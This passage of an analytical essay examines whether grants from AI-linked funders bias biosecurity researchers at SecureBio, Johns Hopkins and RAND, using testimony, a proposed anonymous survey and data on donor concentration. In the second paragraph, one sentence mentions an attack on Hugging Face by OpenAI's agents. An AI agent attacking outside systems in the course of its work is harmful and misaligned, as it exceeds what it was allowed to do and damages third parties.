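Even this comparison would detect only a large change. Suppose readers score each report out of ten and scores typically vary by two points either way, because some models are worse than others. With four reports before the grant and four after it, the average would have to move by nearly three points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Detecting a drift of half a point would take about 250 reports on each side. SecureBio will never write that many about OpenAI, so reassurance has to come from its rules and from individual passages that outsiders can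 check.

Kaufman's statements give some direct evidence that he spoke freely. After the grant was public, he agreed with a critic that OpenAI had been reckless, and he said that people who hadn't been paying attention should think much less of the company after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Few grantees speak that way about a company so closely tied to their donor. The same critic thought every SecureBio report should open by saying that AI development creates more risk than detection can prevent, and should slow down or stop. Kaufman said he personally agreed, but that including this would distract from the technical work and lead people to dismiss it. His reason is sensible, but someone afraid of losing funding would also leave the statement out.

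He thought SecureBio's work would have been delayed by about six months without OpenAI's money. Without money from anyone connected to an AI company, which he would probably take to include Coefficient Giving, he thought SecureBio would have had to shrink a lot or please other funders by doing work it considered less valuable. This is unusually plain testimony that a grantee would change its topic for money, though he was describing what SecureBio would have done with different donors.

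### What researchers say about blowback

Complaints from elsewhere in the field are mostly anonymous. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, a biosecurity researcher in Washington told Politico that funders linked to effective altruism had carried out "an epic infiltration" of policy circles. Politico didn't name the researcher. Someone who depended on those funders would have good reason to ask for anonymity, but the complaint is about influence in Washington and doesn't describe any finding that someone changed or withheld.

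Two scholars of existential risk said that senior colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing a paper critical of how their field works, largely for fear of offending major funders. They said these colleagues had told them privately that critics might no longer get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The scholars didn't name the colleagues and said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

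A man who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy replied that he had looked for a case of the funder punishing a critic and never found one. He said the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the two worked, had dozens of researchers and steady grants, and he couldn't imagine it losing those grants over a single paper. His view deserves less weight because the complaint was about his future employer. But one of the critics largely agreed with him. Her colleagues' reasons had not convinced her, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested that it would behave well. She was troubled that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had acted as if it wouldn't.

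This seems to be the best account of how self-censorship would work here. A tolerant funder can still have a chilling effect if people one level down believe it is intolerant. Its staff may never find out, because the papers that would have tested their tolerance don't get written. But the account rests on a single dispute, over a paper that was published.

Many people have also disagreed in public without visible harm. At RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 according to VentureBeat, the military sociologist Marek Posard called effective altruism's ideas "not particularly helpful" for AI policy. He added that RAND values diversity of thought. Gigi Gronvall pointed out the limits of DNA synthesis screening while working at a center that Open Philanthropy had largely built up. A former employee of another grantee recalled the funder asking for specific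 work only once.

These two kinds of testimony have opposite biases. Grantees who feel free can say so under their own names without hurting their standing with the funder, while those who don't feel free have to speak anonymously or keep quiet, so outsiders can neither count them nor check their stories.

A survey could do better if it protected respondents. Each researcher would toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it came up heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they had ever softened or dropped a claim because of a funder. No single "yes" would reveal whether that person had done so. If 60% said yes, about 50 percentage points would come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, which would imply that about a fifth of researchers had done it. With only 100 respondents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 40%. The field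 may be too small for a precise answer, but even a rough one would improve on anecdotes. Coefficient Giving could easily pay for such a survey, provided somebody else ran it.

### Priorities before and after large grants

Organisations' descriptions of themselves are better evidence of changes in topic than of changes in conclusions. The Johns Hopkins center put health security and public health preparedness first when it announced its $16 million grant. A year later it still listed those subjects, but had added global catastrophic biological risks as a separate priority, which it had agreed to before it took the money. The grant changed what the center worked on, but nothing in these documents shows the center reversing an earlier conclusion.

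RAND changed by adding a new unit, the Meselson Center, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. In late 2023 it was the youngest of RAND's research centers and one of the smallest. Its director, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat that it had worked on detecting unknown pathogens, DNA synthesis screening, risky research, and AI in biology. Open Philanthropy was funding work on all of those subjects elsewhere. Nevo saw nothing odd in his field's ties to effective altruism, because effective altruists had until recently been among the main people working on AI safety and security. If so, RAND could hire people who already held the funder's views, without its own biologists and security experts having to change theirs.

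SecureBio had published hardly anything before its first large grant, so its claims before and after funding can't be properly compared. Its AI division has changed its emphasis since then. Mueller and Donoughe wrote that much of its work in 2025 went into testing whether a model "meaningfully expands harmful biological capabilities", and not only whether it knows biology. Critics of the knowledge tests had already asked for this change, and models are more likely to fail a harder test of real harm, which would make them look less dangerous. Both points weigh against the suspicion that SecureBio changed its standard because models had passed the knowledge tests.

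All three organisations added work that suited their donors, mainly by hiring people and starting programmes. None is known to have changed a result. This is roughly what one would expect if funders chose people who agreed with them and nobody softened a claim. It doesn't rule out softened claims, because the evidence would be in drafts and emails, which grantees don't publish.

### The funder's case for more donors

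Coefficient Giving agrees that the concentration is a problem. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published just before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, says that policy groups in particular need a wider range of donors. The paper also concedes that AI safety funding is concentrated in Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. It admits, for example, that Open Philanthropy was slow to notice that technical safety work had become more worthwhile.

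Its argument is mostly about credibility. A conservative group is more persuasive with recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. It barely discusses whether grantees would speak more freely with several donors. But many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, which suggests that they see some danger in dependence, at least to their reputation.

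Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant gave the Hopkins center $5.3 million a year, about two-thirds of its expected budget. To keep that share below half, the center would have had to raise more than $5.3 million a year from others, twice what it was planning on. Under such a limit, an organisation that already gets half its funding from Good Ventures can accept another dollar from it only when someone else gives a dollar too. Open Philanthropy has sometimes offered formal matches to encourage other donors to give.

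More donors don't necessarily mean more independent judgements, however. Coefficient Giving advises over 20 people who give large amounts to AI safety, and offers to compile a list of recommended grants for each. If ten of them fund a grantee on its advice, the grantee gains ten donors, but the same few staff will have chosen it. The article does welcome advisers who work independently of Coefficient Giving, such as Longview Philanthropy. It also acknowledges that Good Ventures turns down some opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding, so other donors can sometimes fund what Moskovitz and Tuna won't.

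SecureBio has now found a second major donor, as this advice recommends, so it relies less on Coefficient Giving. But it now relies more on the new donor, a foundation whose wealth is tied to the value of the company whose models SecureBio tests.
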